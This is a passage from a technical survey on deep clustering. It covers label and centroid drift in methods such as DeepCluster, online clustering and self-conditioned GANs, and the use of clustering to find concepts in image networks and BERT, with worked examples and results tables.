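Stale centroids can make points appear to change clusters when the groups are intact. Suppose the activations are 0, 1, 9 and 10, with centroids at 0.5 and 9.5, and an update to the encoder adds 6 to every activation. The groups are now 6 and 7, and 15 and 16. All four points are closer to 9.5 than to 0.5, so assigning each to the nearest old centroid puts them all in one cluster. Moving each centroid to the mean of its old members' new activations puts the centroids at 6.5 and 15.5, which restores both clusters.

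Label drift matters during training because another part of the network has usually learned what each cluster number stands for, but it matters little to someone who clusters a finished network once.

### DeepCluster's classifier

DeepCluster is the clearest example of the harm caused by swapped cluster numbers. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training images), it computes an activation for the centre of every image. It keeps the 256 directions along which the activations vary most, rescales the activations so that they vary equally along each direction, and then scales each activation to length 1. K-means sorts the 1.3 million ImageNet images into 10,000 clusters. For the rest of the epoch, the network and a linear classifier on top of it learn to predict each image's cluster number from randomly cropped and flipped copies.

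DeepCluster has two safeguards against collapse. When k-means leaves a cluster empty, DeepCluster picks a non-empty cluster at random, moves the empty cluster's centroid next to its centroid, and splits the non-empty cluster's points between the two. During training, it draws images evenly from all clusters so that large clusters don't dominate the loss.

The classifier has one list of weights for each cluster. Suppose list 17 has learned to give high scores to dogs. After the next reclustering, cluster 17 might contain cars, and list 17 would be worse than a random one. In their paper on SwAV, Caron and colleagues explain that the clusters in one clustering have no known match in the next, so DeepCluster resets the classifier every time, and that this considerably disrupts training. A new classifier spreads its probability roughly evenly over the 10,000 clusters, so its loss is about ln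 10,000 = 9.2. Until it has learned the new clusters, the network receives its gradients through weights that are close to random.

Points also move between clusters. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* measured the NMI between the clusters of successive epochs. The NMI rose during training but levelled off below 0.8, so a significant fraction of the images kept changing clusters until the end. NMI doesn't depend on how the clusters are numbered, so renumbering can't explain these changes. They didn't make training diverge, and the clusters' agreement with the ImageNet classes kept rising. Some images may have moved between clusters with similar content, since there were 10,000 clusters for 1,000 classes.

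DeepCluster's features were good for their time. An AlexNet trained with it reached 44.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet after its convolutional layers were frozen and the layers above them were retrained on the true labels. The best earlier method without labels reached 36.0 percent, and a network trained on labels throughout reached 59.7 percent. The clusters themselves were less impressive on small datasets. In a comparison by Mrabah and colleagues, DeepCluster's accuracy on MNIST was 79.7 percent, slightly below the 80.7 percent of k-means on a frozen autoencoder's activations.

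Caron and colleagues removed the reset in a later version, DeepCluster-v2, by using the k-means centroids as the classifier. The score of cluster *k* is the product of the activation and centroid *k*, so list 17 always fits cluster 17, whatever that cluster now contains, and swapped numbers do no harm. Training updates only the encoder, so the centroids go stale during each epoch. DeepCluster spent a third of its training time computing new activations for k-means, so DeepCluster-v2 instead clusters activations saved from the previous epoch, which are slightly out of date. DeepCluster-v2 didn't collapse in their experiments, even without the two safeguards.

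Old activations do more harm early in training. Caron and colleagues trained SwAV for 15 epochs before using stored activations from recent batches, because the network changes so much in the first epochs that the stored activations disturbed training.

### Updating the labels continuously

Another way to avoid the reset is to change the clusters a little at every step. Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Online Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, kept two memories for this purpose, one with an activation and a cluster number for every image, and another with the centroids. They ran k-means once on the whole dataset to fill both. Each training step then does the following:

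1. The network computes activations for a batch of 512 images.
2. The network and the classifier learn to predict the cluster numbers stored for these images.
3. The stored activation of each image becomes the average of its old value and the new activation, scaled to length 1. The image then joins the cluster with the nearest centroid.
4. Every tenth step, the method recomputes the centroids of the clusters that have gained or lost images.

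The classifier never needs a reset, because cluster 17 in one step is nearly the same as cluster 17 in the next. But the method always works with stale activations. An epoch has about 2,500 steps, so many of the stored activations were computed thousands of updates ago. DeepCluster's way of reducing activations to 256 numbers doesn't work on such a mixture, so Zhan and colleagues used a small trainable network instead. They also tried recomputing the centroids less often, on a subset of 90,000 images, and saw no significant loss within a reasonable range. *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Online Constrained K-Means* (2021) points out another drawback, that the method has to keep the activations of all images in memory to avoid collapse.

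One step in the method still abruptly changes what a cluster number means. When a cluster has 20 images or fewer, the method moves them to the nearest larger clusters. It then uses k-means to split the largest cluster in two and gives one half the freed number. This prevents empty clusters and affects few images at a time.

Zhan and colleagues recorded how many images in each batch changed cluster. Nearly all of them did at the beginning, and the share then fell to a low level without reaching zero. Since the numbers mostly keep their meaning here, these are nearly all real moves. The training loss ended at about 2.0, against 2.9 for DeepCluster. The activations were better too, as these results for ResNet-50 show:

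| Test | DeepCluster | Online Deep Clustering | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear classifier, best layer (accuracy) | 52.2 | 57.6 | 75.5 |
| VOC2007 (mean average precision) | 69.1 | 78.2 | 88.0 |
| VOC2007, few labelled images (mean average precision) | 46.9 | 57.1 | 75.4 |

VOC2007 is a set of photographs of everyday objects, and mean average precision measures how reliably a classifier ranks the photographs that contain an object above the others. Steadier labels probably don't explain the whole gain. Zhan and colleagues' ResNet-50 version of DeepCluster used a filter that removes colour, while their continuous method was trained on colour images and had the additional small network. These differences remained in a test that started both methods from the same DeepCluster network. After 120 more epochs, mean average precision on VOC2007 had risen from 69.1 to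 70.0 with DeepCluster and to 77.0 with the continuous method.

Some of the 10,000 clusters matched no ImageNet class but were easy to name, such as "hand", "animal in cage" and "person leads dog with a rope".

### Feature drift

Mrabah and colleagues use the term feature drift for what happens when a second loss competes with a network's main loss and undoes what the network has learned from it. This is different from stale centroids or changing labels. In their case, the main loss groups the activations, which discards differences between members of a cluster, while the second loss, reconstruction, requires keeping them all. Reducing feature drift tends to increase feature randomness, the harm from training on partly wrong pseudo-labels described in an earlier section, and vice versa. A small weight on reconstruction lets the network learn features that fit the wrong labels, and a large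 weight keeps it from maintaining its clusters.

One measure of feature drift is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the clustering and reconstruction losses. Suppose the clustering loss would change two of the network's weights by (1, 0) and the reconstruction loss would change them by (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine is −0.8. Adding the two changes equally gives (0.2, 0.6), so only a fifth of the progress on clustering remains. If reconstruction counts double, the sum is (−0.6, 1.2), and clustering gets worse. If the reconstruction loss would instead change the weights by (0, 1), the cosine is 0 and reconstruction doesn't affect the progress on clustering, however much it counts.

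In this example, the balance between the losses matters much more when they conflict, and the researchers' experiments are consistent with this. They trained a version of IDEC, which adds reconstruction to DEC's clustering loss, on MNIST. The cosine was negative throughout training. Of seven settings for the balance between the losses, from 0.001 to 1,000, only 0.01 gave an acceptable result. Accuracy also fluctuated during training, which they attribute to the conflict.

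Their own method, Adversarial Deep Embedded Clustering (ADEC), uses the reconstruction loss to train only the decoder. The encoder learns from the clustering loss and from a discriminator, as in a GAN, which penalises activations that the decoder can't turn into realistic images. The encoder can therefore discard differences within a cluster as long as the decoded image looks real. By the end, the decoder turned images of the same class into nearly the same blurry picture. For a fair comparison, Mrabah and colleagues gave all three methods the same pretraining:

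| Data (accuracy in percent) | DEC, no reconstruction | IDEC, reconstruction trains the encoder | ADEC, reconstruction trains only the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| USPS digits | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| FashionMNIST | 57.5 | 57.5 | 58.6 |
| 10,000 Reuters stories | 81.4 | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| Protein levels in mice | 26.7 | 18.8 | 50.0 |

ADEC had the highest accuracy on all five datasets, but its lead was small on four of them. The improved pretraining mattered much more on MNIST, where DEC scored only 86.3 percent without it. Keeping the reconstruction loss on the encoder raised accuracy on the digits but lowered it on the news stories and proteins, so feature drift doesn't always outweigh the benefit of reconstruction. The large gain on the protein data is less impressive than it looks, because an older method without a neural network scored 49.7 percent.

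Later work changes the balance between feature randomness and feature drift during training instead of keeping it fixed. *Rethinking Graph Auto-Encoder Models for Attributed Graph Clustering* (2021) studies networks that cluster the nodes of a graph. Its method allows feature drift at first and gradually reduces it, while a second mechanism delays feature randomness. This improved clustering on standard benchmarks.

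### The self-conditioned GAN

In a GAN, two networks depend on the cluster numbers, so swapped numbers can do more damage. GANs trained on labelled data suffer less from mode collapse, because the generator has to produce images of every class. To reduce mode collapse without labels, *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the classes with clusters of the discriminator's own activations.

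The generator receives random noise and a cluster number, and the discriminator has a separate output for each cluster. Output *c* learns to give high scores to real images from cluster *c* and low scores to images generated for *c*. A generator that produces only dogs therefore gets low scores for every cluster that contains no dogs. Training samples each cluster number in proportion to the cluster's size in the real data, whereas ClusterGAN samples all its codes equally often.

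The first clusters come from a discriminator with random weights. Liu and colleagues run k-means with 100 clusters on the activations of its last hidden layer, and repeat this at intervals as the discriminator learns (every 25,000 training steps for CIFAR-10). To save time, each run uses a random subset of the images, 25,000 of them for CIFAR-10. Two stabilisers keep the new clusters close to the old ones:

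- **Starting from the old clusters.** Each k-means run starts from the average new activation of the images in each old cluster. This is the repair for stale centroids in the example where every activation grew by 6. It makes k-means more likely to find similar groups, and cluster 17 usually stays close to the old cluster 17.
- **Hungarian matching.** After k-means has finished, the algorithm renumbers the new clusters so that the old clusters lose as few images as possible, as with the images a to f. Matching doesn't change which images are together.

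If cluster labels drift during training, the generator might suddenly have to draw cars for a cluster number that used to mean dogs. Much of the generator depends on that number. In a layer with 1,024 units, 663 stood for different things in different clusters, for example people in one and trees in another.

Liu and colleagues tested for mode collapse on Stacked-MNIST, in which each image combines three random digits, one per colour channel, giving 1,000 possible combinations. On CIFAR-10 they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a trained classifier's activations on real and generated images. Lower values mean the two sets are more alike.

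| Method | Combinations found (of 1,000) | FID on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 133.4 | 28.1 |
| GAN with random cluster numbers | 240.0 | 29.0 |
| Self-conditioned GAN, clusters updated at every step | 995.8 | 31.6 |
| Self-conditioned GAN | 1,000 | 18.0 |
| GAN with true class labels | 1,000 | 23.6 |

Random numbers brought little benefit, so the clusters' content matters, not just the division into 100 parts. GANs whose discriminator looks at several images at once also found all 1,000 combinations. The stronger result is the FID, which was better than with true labels. Part of this advantage may come from the number of clusters, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. With 10 clusters instead of 100, the FID was 32.6, worse than a plain GAN's. It was 19.2 with 25 clusters and 20.8 with 1,000.

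Updating the clusters at every step worked on the artificial data but not on photographs, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the frequent changes made training unstable. Frequent updates did help Zhan and colleagues, whose method smooths each image's stored activation over several epochs. This smoothing may have made the frequent changes less harmful.

To find out what the stabilisers contribute, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time. They did this with and without R1 regularisation, a common addition to GAN training that penalises a discriminator whose output changes sharply around real images. Each number is an average FID over five runs on CIFAR-10:

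| Stabilisers | Without R1 | With R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25.4 | 22.7 |
| Starting from the old clusters only | 18.9 | 23.3 |
| Hungarian matching only | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Both | 18.0 | 22.8 |

Without R1, dropping both stabilisers raised the FID from 18.0 to 25.4 and lowered the NMI between successive clusterings from 0.74 to 0.55. NMI doesn't depend on how the clusters are numbered, so the images themselves must have been moving between clusters more often. But matching alone, which corrects only the numbering, undid about three quarters of the rise in FID, so much of the damage seems to come from swapped numbers. Either stabiliser alone gives most of the benefit, and the difference between using one and using both is about as large as the uncertainty in the averages.

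With R1, the stabilisers made no clear difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that R1 steadies GAN training enough for it to withstand unstable clusters. But R1 also made the results worse overall, with a best FID of 22.0. They suspect that it makes the discriminator's activations worse for clustering. On ImageNet, a linear classifier reached 30.7 percent accuracy on activations from a discriminator trained with R1, compared with 59.8 percent without R1.

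On larger datasets, the method lowered the FID from 54.2 to 40.3 on ImageNet and from 14.2 to 9.6 on Places365, a set of 1.8 million photographs of scenes. GANs with true labels did better, at 35.1 and 8.1. The clusters helped the generator even though they agreed only weakly with the true classes. Their NMI was 0.17 on both datasets, while random clusters would score below 0.01. Many clusters grouped pictures of people or animals from different classes.

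### Clusters that stop changing too early

DEC stops training once almost no points change cluster, but this can happen either because the clusters are good or because the network can no longer correct bad ones. Miklautz and colleagues call the second case the reclustering barrier. When this happens, accuracy stalls early, and rerunning k-means doesn't end the stall. On USPS digits, for example, IDEC's accuracy stayed level for hundreds of epochs.

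They tracked three things to find out why: the spread of the activations within each true class, the distance between classes, and how much the clusters changed from one epoch to the next, measured as 1 minus the NMI. On a set of traffic signs, rerunning k-means barely changed any of the three. The network had already pulled each cluster, including the wrongly assigned examples, into a tight group, so k-means found the same groups again.

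Take the earlier activations 0, 1, 4, 9 and 10, where the point at 4 joins 0 and 1 although it belongs with 9 and 10. Training then pulls each group together, so that 0, 1 and 4 move to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and 9 and 10 move to 9.4 and 9.6. The wrong grouping now has a k-means error of 0.04, while the correct one has an error of about 54 because the misplaced point is so far from its true group. Rerunning k-means therefore won't correct the grouping, and a gradient from that clustering won't separate the point from its neighbours.

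The remedy, BRB (for "breaking the reclustering barrier"), partly undoes the training. Every 20 epochs, it replaces each weight $\theta$ of most of the encoder's layers with

$$0.8\,\theta + 0.2\,\phi$$

where $\phi$ is a new random value like those the network started with. A weight of 0.50 with a random value of −0.10 becomes 0.38. The encoder keeps most of what it has learned, but its clusters spread out. The old centroids no longer fit the changed activations, so BRB reruns k-means on a sample of 10,000 points, and normal training resumes. Miklautz and colleagues leave the encoder's last layer alone, because resetting it disturbed the activations too much.

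After a reset, many more points were almost equally far from their two nearest centroids, so they could change cluster more easily. The clusters also changed far more than after reclustering alone. Accuracy dropped briefly, then rose above its earlier level. On MNIST, the classes ended up more tightly packed with BRB than without it, so the harm seems to come from packing them before the assignments are right.

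BRB improved the results in 88 percent of runs of DEC, IDEC and DCN on eight image datasets, and added about 1 percent to the running time. It needed both the weight reset and the reclustering. Resetting the weights without reclustering made DCN about 10 percent worse on the traffic signs, and reclustering without a reset made it worse on USPS. In a further test on small images of digits, changing the cluster labels without resetting the weights left accuracy below 80 percent, compared with over 85 percent for BRB.

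The gains were largest without pretraining, when the first clusters are worst. On the same small digits, DEC's accuracy rose from 61 to 77 percent without pretraining or altered copies of the images. The gains were smaller when the network had first learned to recognise altered copies of the same image, which gives much better initial clusters. CIFAR-100-20 contains small photographs in 20 broad categories:

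| Method (accuracy in percent) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with BRB | CIFAR-100-20 | CIFAR-100-20 with BRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEC | 88.3 | 90.6 | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| IDEC | 88.3 | 90.7 | 52.7 | 55.4 |
| DCN | 88.6 | 91.2 | 53.3 | 56.9 |

These are the best scores on the test images, and they include a final stage in which the network retrains on its own labels.

*An Approach Towards Learning K-means-friendly Deep Latent Representation* (2024), however, reports that recomputing the centroids after every epoch was important for its k-means method, though it gives no theoretical reason. The two findings are compatible if reclustering mainly updates outdated centroids, which helps when the activations have moved and the groups are still loose but can't separate points that the encoder has already merged. Miklautz and colleagues tested only methods that represent clusters by centroids, leaving open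 whether deep clustering based on density or on merging trees stalls in the same way.

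## Which concepts has clustering found in image networks?

The methods in the previous four sections cluster activations or codes as part of training a network. Clustering can also show what a network has learned after training, as Elman's tree did. Image networks suit this well, because anyone can look at the pictures in a cluster and try to name what they share.

### Automatic Concept-based Explanations

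Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE that looks for the concepts behind one class of an image classifier. Earlier tools could measure how much "stripes" mattered to the class "zebra", but a person had to think of stripes and collect pictures of them first. ACE finds the candidates itself. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, using 50 pictures from each of 100 classes. For each class, ACE does the following:

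1. It cuts every picture into segments of neighbouring, similar pixels. It does this three times, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures. A class yields 50 × 145 = 7,250 segments.
2. It resizes each segment to the network's input size, pads it with grey and passes it through the network, saving the activation from a late layer.
3. It runs k-means on these activations with 25 clusters and keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each centroid. At most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments survive.
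4. It discards weak clusters. A cluster stays if its segments come from more than half of the pictures, if they come from more than a quarter and number over 50, or if they number over 100. (These sizes must refer to the clusters before trimming, since no trimmed cluster has more than 40 segments.) Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van and forms a cluster, while grass that appears in only one picture drops out.
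5. It scores how much each remaining concept affects the class.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two clustering algorithms that don't need a fixed number of clusters, but k-means followed by trimming gave the best results.

The score in the last step is called TCAV. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the concept's segments from other activations, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, $c$, represents the concept. The score is the share of the class's pictures for which a small step along $c$ would raise the network's output for that class:

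$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : \nabla f_k(x)\cdot c > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of pictures of class *k*, and $\nabla f_k(x)$ is the gradient of the class's output with respect to the layer's activation. If $c$ is (0.6, 0.8) and a picture's gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the dot product is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so the picture counts toward the score. If the gradient is (0.1, −0.2), the dot product is −0.10, so the picture doesn't count. Only the sign matters, so a concept that raises the output slightly in every picture gets the full score of 1.

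The TCAV score can also be high for a concept the classifier doesn't use. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a classifier that depends only on an animal's colour, in a dataset where 90 percent of the cats are white and 90 percent of the dogs are black. The directions for "cat" and "white" may nearly coincide, and "cat" would then get a high TCAV score.

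### How people and the network responded to ACE's concepts

Thirty people tested whether the clusters make sense. In one test, they saw six images and had to pick the one that didn't belong. They were right 99 percent of the time when the other five came from an ACE concept, and 97 percent when they came from a concept that people had labelled by hand. In another, they chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and picked the concept 95.6 percent of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56 percent gave the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77 percent of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". So people agreed more on which segments belonged together than on what the concept was. Trimming each cluster to the segments near its centroid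 also made it easier to pick the image that didn't belong.

To test whether the network's predictions depend on these concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 new pictures from the same classes, matched their segments to the concepts, and added or removed concepts in order of importance. With only the five most important concepts visible, the network reached about 80 percent of its original accuracy. Removing those five instead made it misclassify more than 80 percent of the pictures it had previously classified correctly.

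They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. The network assigned more than 80 percent of these collages to the right class for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40 percent for over half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 percent of the time. Patches of zebra skin, without a whole animal, were enough for the network to classify a collage as "zebra".

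Some of the important concepts are ones a person would choose, such as the lettering on a police van, but others are surprising. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected contained a jersey. The method also returned apparent duplicates, such as three ocean concepts (wavy, calm and shiny) with similarly high scores. The network may represent the three surfaces differently, or k-means may have split one group because it had to produce 25 clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues leave this open. A few clusters made no sense to people, though none of these was among the top five concepts of any class.

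### Segments unlike the training images

Inception-V3 was trained on whole photographs, but ACE gives it enlarged fragments surrounded by grey, and a network can behave unpredictably on inputs that far from its training data. The clusters may therefore partly reflect the outline of a fragment or the amount of grey around it. The deletion test is also affected. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, point out that ACE deletes a concept by painting its pixels grey, and that nobody knows whether this removes the concept completely or leaves the others untouched. Accuracy might fall because the network needed the jersey, or only because it performs badly on pictures full of grey holes. Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests too unreliable to use as a benchmark.

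Resizing segments causes a separate problem because it discards their size. Ignoring size can help, as when ACE put car windows of two sizes in one cluster. But *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), which keeps the original scale and was tested against ACE on pictures that included metal parts, reports a case where ACE's best run found about ten valid concepts and only half were meaningful. SPACE found only one concept there, but it fitted. *FACE* (2025) adds that cutting along colour boundaries fragments objects and creates artificial edges. In FACE's tests on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ACE scored well below methods that replace clustering with matrix factorisation. But those scores come from inserting and deleting concepts, so Kumar and Ahuja's doubts about deletion also apply to them.

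The reason for cutting segments out, though, is that an activation at one position in a late layer also carries information from the surrounding image, so a cluster of "wheel" activations might partly reflect the road. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) keeps the cut-out step for this reason, setting everything outside the segment to zero. As a compromise, *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) sends the mask through the network along with the image and, at each layer, fills the cells next to the edge with the average of their visible neighbours. The network can then process an irregular region without filling the missing part with a colour.

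### Neural Activation Patterns

Another way around the problem is to cluster whole, unaltered images. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) does this for any chosen layer, without class labels. Each unit in an image network produces a grid of values, one for each position in the picture. A dog on the left and a dog on the right would give different grids, so the method first reduces each grid to a single number, such as its mean.

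It then divides each unit's values by the unit's largest absolute value on any input. Suppose one unit ranges from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1. Two images that differ by 6 on the first unit and by 1 on the second have a squared distance of 36 + 1, so the second unit hardly counts. After the division, the terms are 0.36 and 1. Nobody knows in advance which unit matters more to the next layer, so the division keeps a unit from counting more just because its scale is larger. Zero stays at zero, so it still means that the feature is absent.

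Bäuerle and colleagues ruled out k-means because the number of concepts in a layer is unknown. They used HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm that needs only a minimum cluster size, which they set to five. They took the smallest clusters in the tree it builds because the larger ones were hard to interpret.

In the first layer of a small network trained on MNIST, the clusters separated 1s that lean left, lean right or stand straight. Clusters in later layers of larger networks were more abstract. In ResNet-50, one picture of a moving van was in a cluster of objects in nature in an earlier layer, then in a cluster of vehicles, and finally in one of moving vans. Inception-V3 had clusters of plain backgrounds, then of blue birds, then of indigo buntings. In a late layer of another ResNet, one cluster consisted of pictures of people holding fish. Almost all the training pictures of the tench, a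 freshwater fish, showed anglers with their catch, so the network may have learned the scene instead of the fish.

The clusters depend on how the activations are analyzed as well as on the network. In an early layer of Inception-V3, pictures with an artificial white background formed three clusters when the activations were summarized by their mean. Adding the standard deviation put most of these pictures in one cluster, and using the maximum mixed them with pictures that contained something white. More input images generally gave more and finer clusters. Tuononen and colleagues found with ResNet-50 that the settings of HDBSCAN also matter. Eight machine-learning practitioners gave similar names to the clusters, but this check was informal and used hand-picked examples. Bäuerle and colleagues do not measure how much a cluster affects the output, and suggest testing the clusters with TCAV.

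### Object parts in an image generator

An image generator has activations for every region of the image it produces, so these can be clustered even though there is no input image to divide up. In *Editing in Style*, Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020) did this with StyleGAN, a GAN that builds an image in layers of increasing resolution. They used a layer with a 32 × 32 grid, in which each position has its own list of numbers and corresponds to a patch of the final image. The 200 images they generated gave 204,800 points. They clustered these with spherical k-means, which uses cosine similarity, and did not give the algorithm each point's position or source image.

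When Collins and colleagues coloured each position by its cluster, the clusters formed coherent regions. These included the eyes, nose and mouth in a face generator, and the bed, pillows and windows in a bedroom generator. StyleGAN had never received labels for these parts. However, they chose the layer and number of clusters that gave the most sensible parts, and merged clusters by hand when several covered one part. The maps therefore show that k-means can divide a layer into such parts, but not that it would do so by default.

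Collins and colleagues' editing experiment is better evidence, because it changes the generator's behaviour. Each unit in a layer has a scale, called its style, that differs from image to image. For each cluster, they computed what share of each unit's squared activation falls inside it. To give one face the eyes of another, they copied the other face's styles only for units that are active mainly in the "eyes" cluster. They started with the units most specific to the eyes and added more until the expected effect outside the eyes reached a set limit. Changing a network's activations while it runs to change its output is called steering.

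Across 50,000 generated faces, edits to the eyes and mouth stayed largely within those regions. Edits to the nose also changed the rest of the face slightly, so the nose is less separate from the other parts in the generator than the clean cluster map suggests. The images stayed fairly realistic, with FID rising from 4.4 to 5.4 for faces and from 2.8 to 4.5 for bedrooms. FID is a weak check here, though, because an older method that pastes activations from one face into another also scored 5.4 and left visibly misaligned noses.

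### Clusters of patches in CLIP

A more recent method, CCI, clusters positions and tests the effect of each cluster without grey padding. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) applies it to CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The paper's most detailed study uses a version of CLIP that divides a picture into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and produces an activation for each. CCI groups the patches of a single picture with k-means, for example into seven clusters. It then blocks one cluster at a time inside the network, rather than painting over the pixels. Transformers pass information between patches through attention, and CCI sets the attention paid to the blocked patches to zero in every layer.

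A cluster's importance is how much blocking it lowers the similarity between the picture and a text, such as the name of the picture's class. Suppose the similarity is 0.30, and blocking each of three clusters separately gives 0.20, 0.28 and 0.30. The drops are 0.10, 0.02 and 0, which CCI converts into weights of 0.83, 0.17 and 0 and draws as a heat map.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the heat maps by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with random noise, about 0.5 percent of the picture at a time, and measuring how fast accuracy fell. They also ran the test in reverse, revealing the highest-ranked pixels first on a blank image. The scores are areas under the accuracy curves, and the comparison is with Grad-ECLIP, the best of the earlier methods on these tests:

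| Test | Grad-ECLIP | CCI |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, deletion (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.181 |
| ImageNet, insertion (higher is better) | 0.384 | 0.418 |
| Finding the picture for a caption, deletion | 0.267 | 0.106 |
| Finding the picture for a caption, insertion | 0.320 | 0.351 |

The improvement is large for deletion and modest for insertion. Kumar and Ahuja's objection still applies to the scores, because pictures full of noise are also unlike CLIP's training data, but it applies less to the clusters themselves. Unlike ACE, CCI clusters each picture separately. It doesn't connect the "water" cluster of one picture to that of the next, so someone looking for recurring concepts would still have to match them.

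### Backgrounds and textures

Many of the clusters in this section, such as ClusterGAN's codes for blue and white backgrounds, group images by an object's setting rather than by the object itself. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), whose networks learn concepts without concept labels, found concepts for horses and trucks in CIFAR-10, but also one for dark backgrounds and one for animals on light backgrounds. Such clusters count as mistakes when measured against the dataset's classes, since a cluster of dark pictures mixes animals with objects and lowers both clustering accuracy and NMI.

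*Clustering for Explainability*, by Lambert, Soni and colleagues, lists irrelevant background segments among ACE's weaknesses. But whether a background is irrelevant depends on the network. ACE found asphalt in the police van pictures, and its score showed that asphalt didn't matter. In the basketball pictures, jerseys mattered most, even though they aren't part of the ball. Removing background segments beforehand would have hidden the jersey result, which is the more useful of the two.

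Such properties can help a network classify images. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) ran k-means on texture features from an early layer of an ImageNet classifier. One cluster consisted of watery textures and was strongly associated with turtles, fish and birds. A network that learns "water" as a shortcut for these classes will do well on most pictures but worse on unusual ones, such as a crab on grass. The effect also appears in the last layer. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes a tree of classes built by agglomerative clustering from the last layer of a small ResNet. The tree grouped classes by how similar their typical backgrounds look rather than by zoology.

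A cluster of image backgrounds may not affect a network's predictions. Early layers respond to brightness and colour in every image, so a cluster of white backgrounds is unsurprising there, and later layers may ignore it. *RaVL* (2024) looks for clusters associated with errors. It clusters the features of image regions in networks like CLIP, then ranks each cluster by how much the accuracy for a class changes depending on whether the cluster's feature is present. A high rank means that errors are correlated with the feature, which a heat map for a single image can't show.

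Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to estimate how often the background causes CLIP's errors. They used a separate network to outline objects, and counted an error as caused by the background if the heat map for CLIP's wrong answer lay mostly on the background. This was true of 9.1 percent of CLIP's errors on ImageNet, while 46.6 percent were confusions between similar classes, such as two species of ape. An existing benchmark sorts animal photographs into easy and hard sets, assuming that unusual backgrounds make the hard ones difficult. CLIP misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy set and 46.6 percent of the hard set, but the share of errors attributed to the background was about the same in both, at 6.2 and 7.3 percent.

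These figures leave out cases where the shortcut gives the right answer. For example, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the water around it, so that picture doesn't count as an error. To expose such cases, Agarwal and colleagues placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings each. Accuracy fell by 24 points on average, but by more than 50 for some classes and hardly at all for others. The share of errors driven by the background rose to 15.6 percent. Shrinking the object also raised this share, from 23.6 to 50.7 percent for one version of CLIP.

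## Which concepts has clustering found in language models?

Clusters of words are harder to judge than clusters of pictures, because the same word can fall into different clusters in different sentences, and the word alone may not show why. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model, and had people look at the words in each cluster along with the sentences they came from.

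They started with 250,000 sentences of news, about 5 million words. They dropped function words such as "the" and words that occurred only once or more than ten times, which left about 210,000 occurrences. For each occurrence, they saved the activation at each of BERT's 12 layers, averaging the activations when BERT had split a word into several tokens. They then sorted each layer's activations into 1,000 clusters.

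Like Elman, they used agglomerative clustering. Ward's criterion decided which clusters to merge next. It picks the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the points and their centroids. Merging clusters *A* and *B* adds

$$\frac{n_A\,n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B \rVert^2$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of points in the clusters and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are their centroids. For the points 0, 1, 9 and 10, merging 0 with 1 adds 0.5. Merging the two finished pairs adds 81, which raises the error from 1.0 to 82, so that merger comes last. Elbow curves gave no reliable number of clusters, so Dalvi and colleagues settled on 1,000 by trial. They wanted to avoid both clusters of more than 1,000 occurrences and large numbers of clusters with fewer than five different words.

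### What people saw in BERT's clusters

Labelling clusters is slow, so three annotators looked at a random 279 of the last layer's 1,000 clusters. They counted a cluster as meaningful if its words shared anything a person could name, whether in meaning, grammar, spelling or position in the sentence. Of the 279 clusters, 243 (87.1 percent) were meaningful. The annotators' final set had 174 different labels, 152 of which described meaning.

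Each annotator's answers matched the final decision about 92 percent of the time, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. Two people who each said yes to a random 87 percent of the clusters would agree on about 78 percent. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Dalvi and colleagues didn't include groups of random words, so we can't tell how often the annotators would have found a common property in those.

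Many clusters were narrower than the categories linguists normally use. One contained decimal percentages, and its nearest neighbour in the tree contained decimal amounts of money. Others contained places in Germany, superlatives ending in "-est", or sea animals as distinct from land animals. The annotators also judged whether each of 187 clusters formed a meaningful larger group with its neighbour in the tree, and 142 did.

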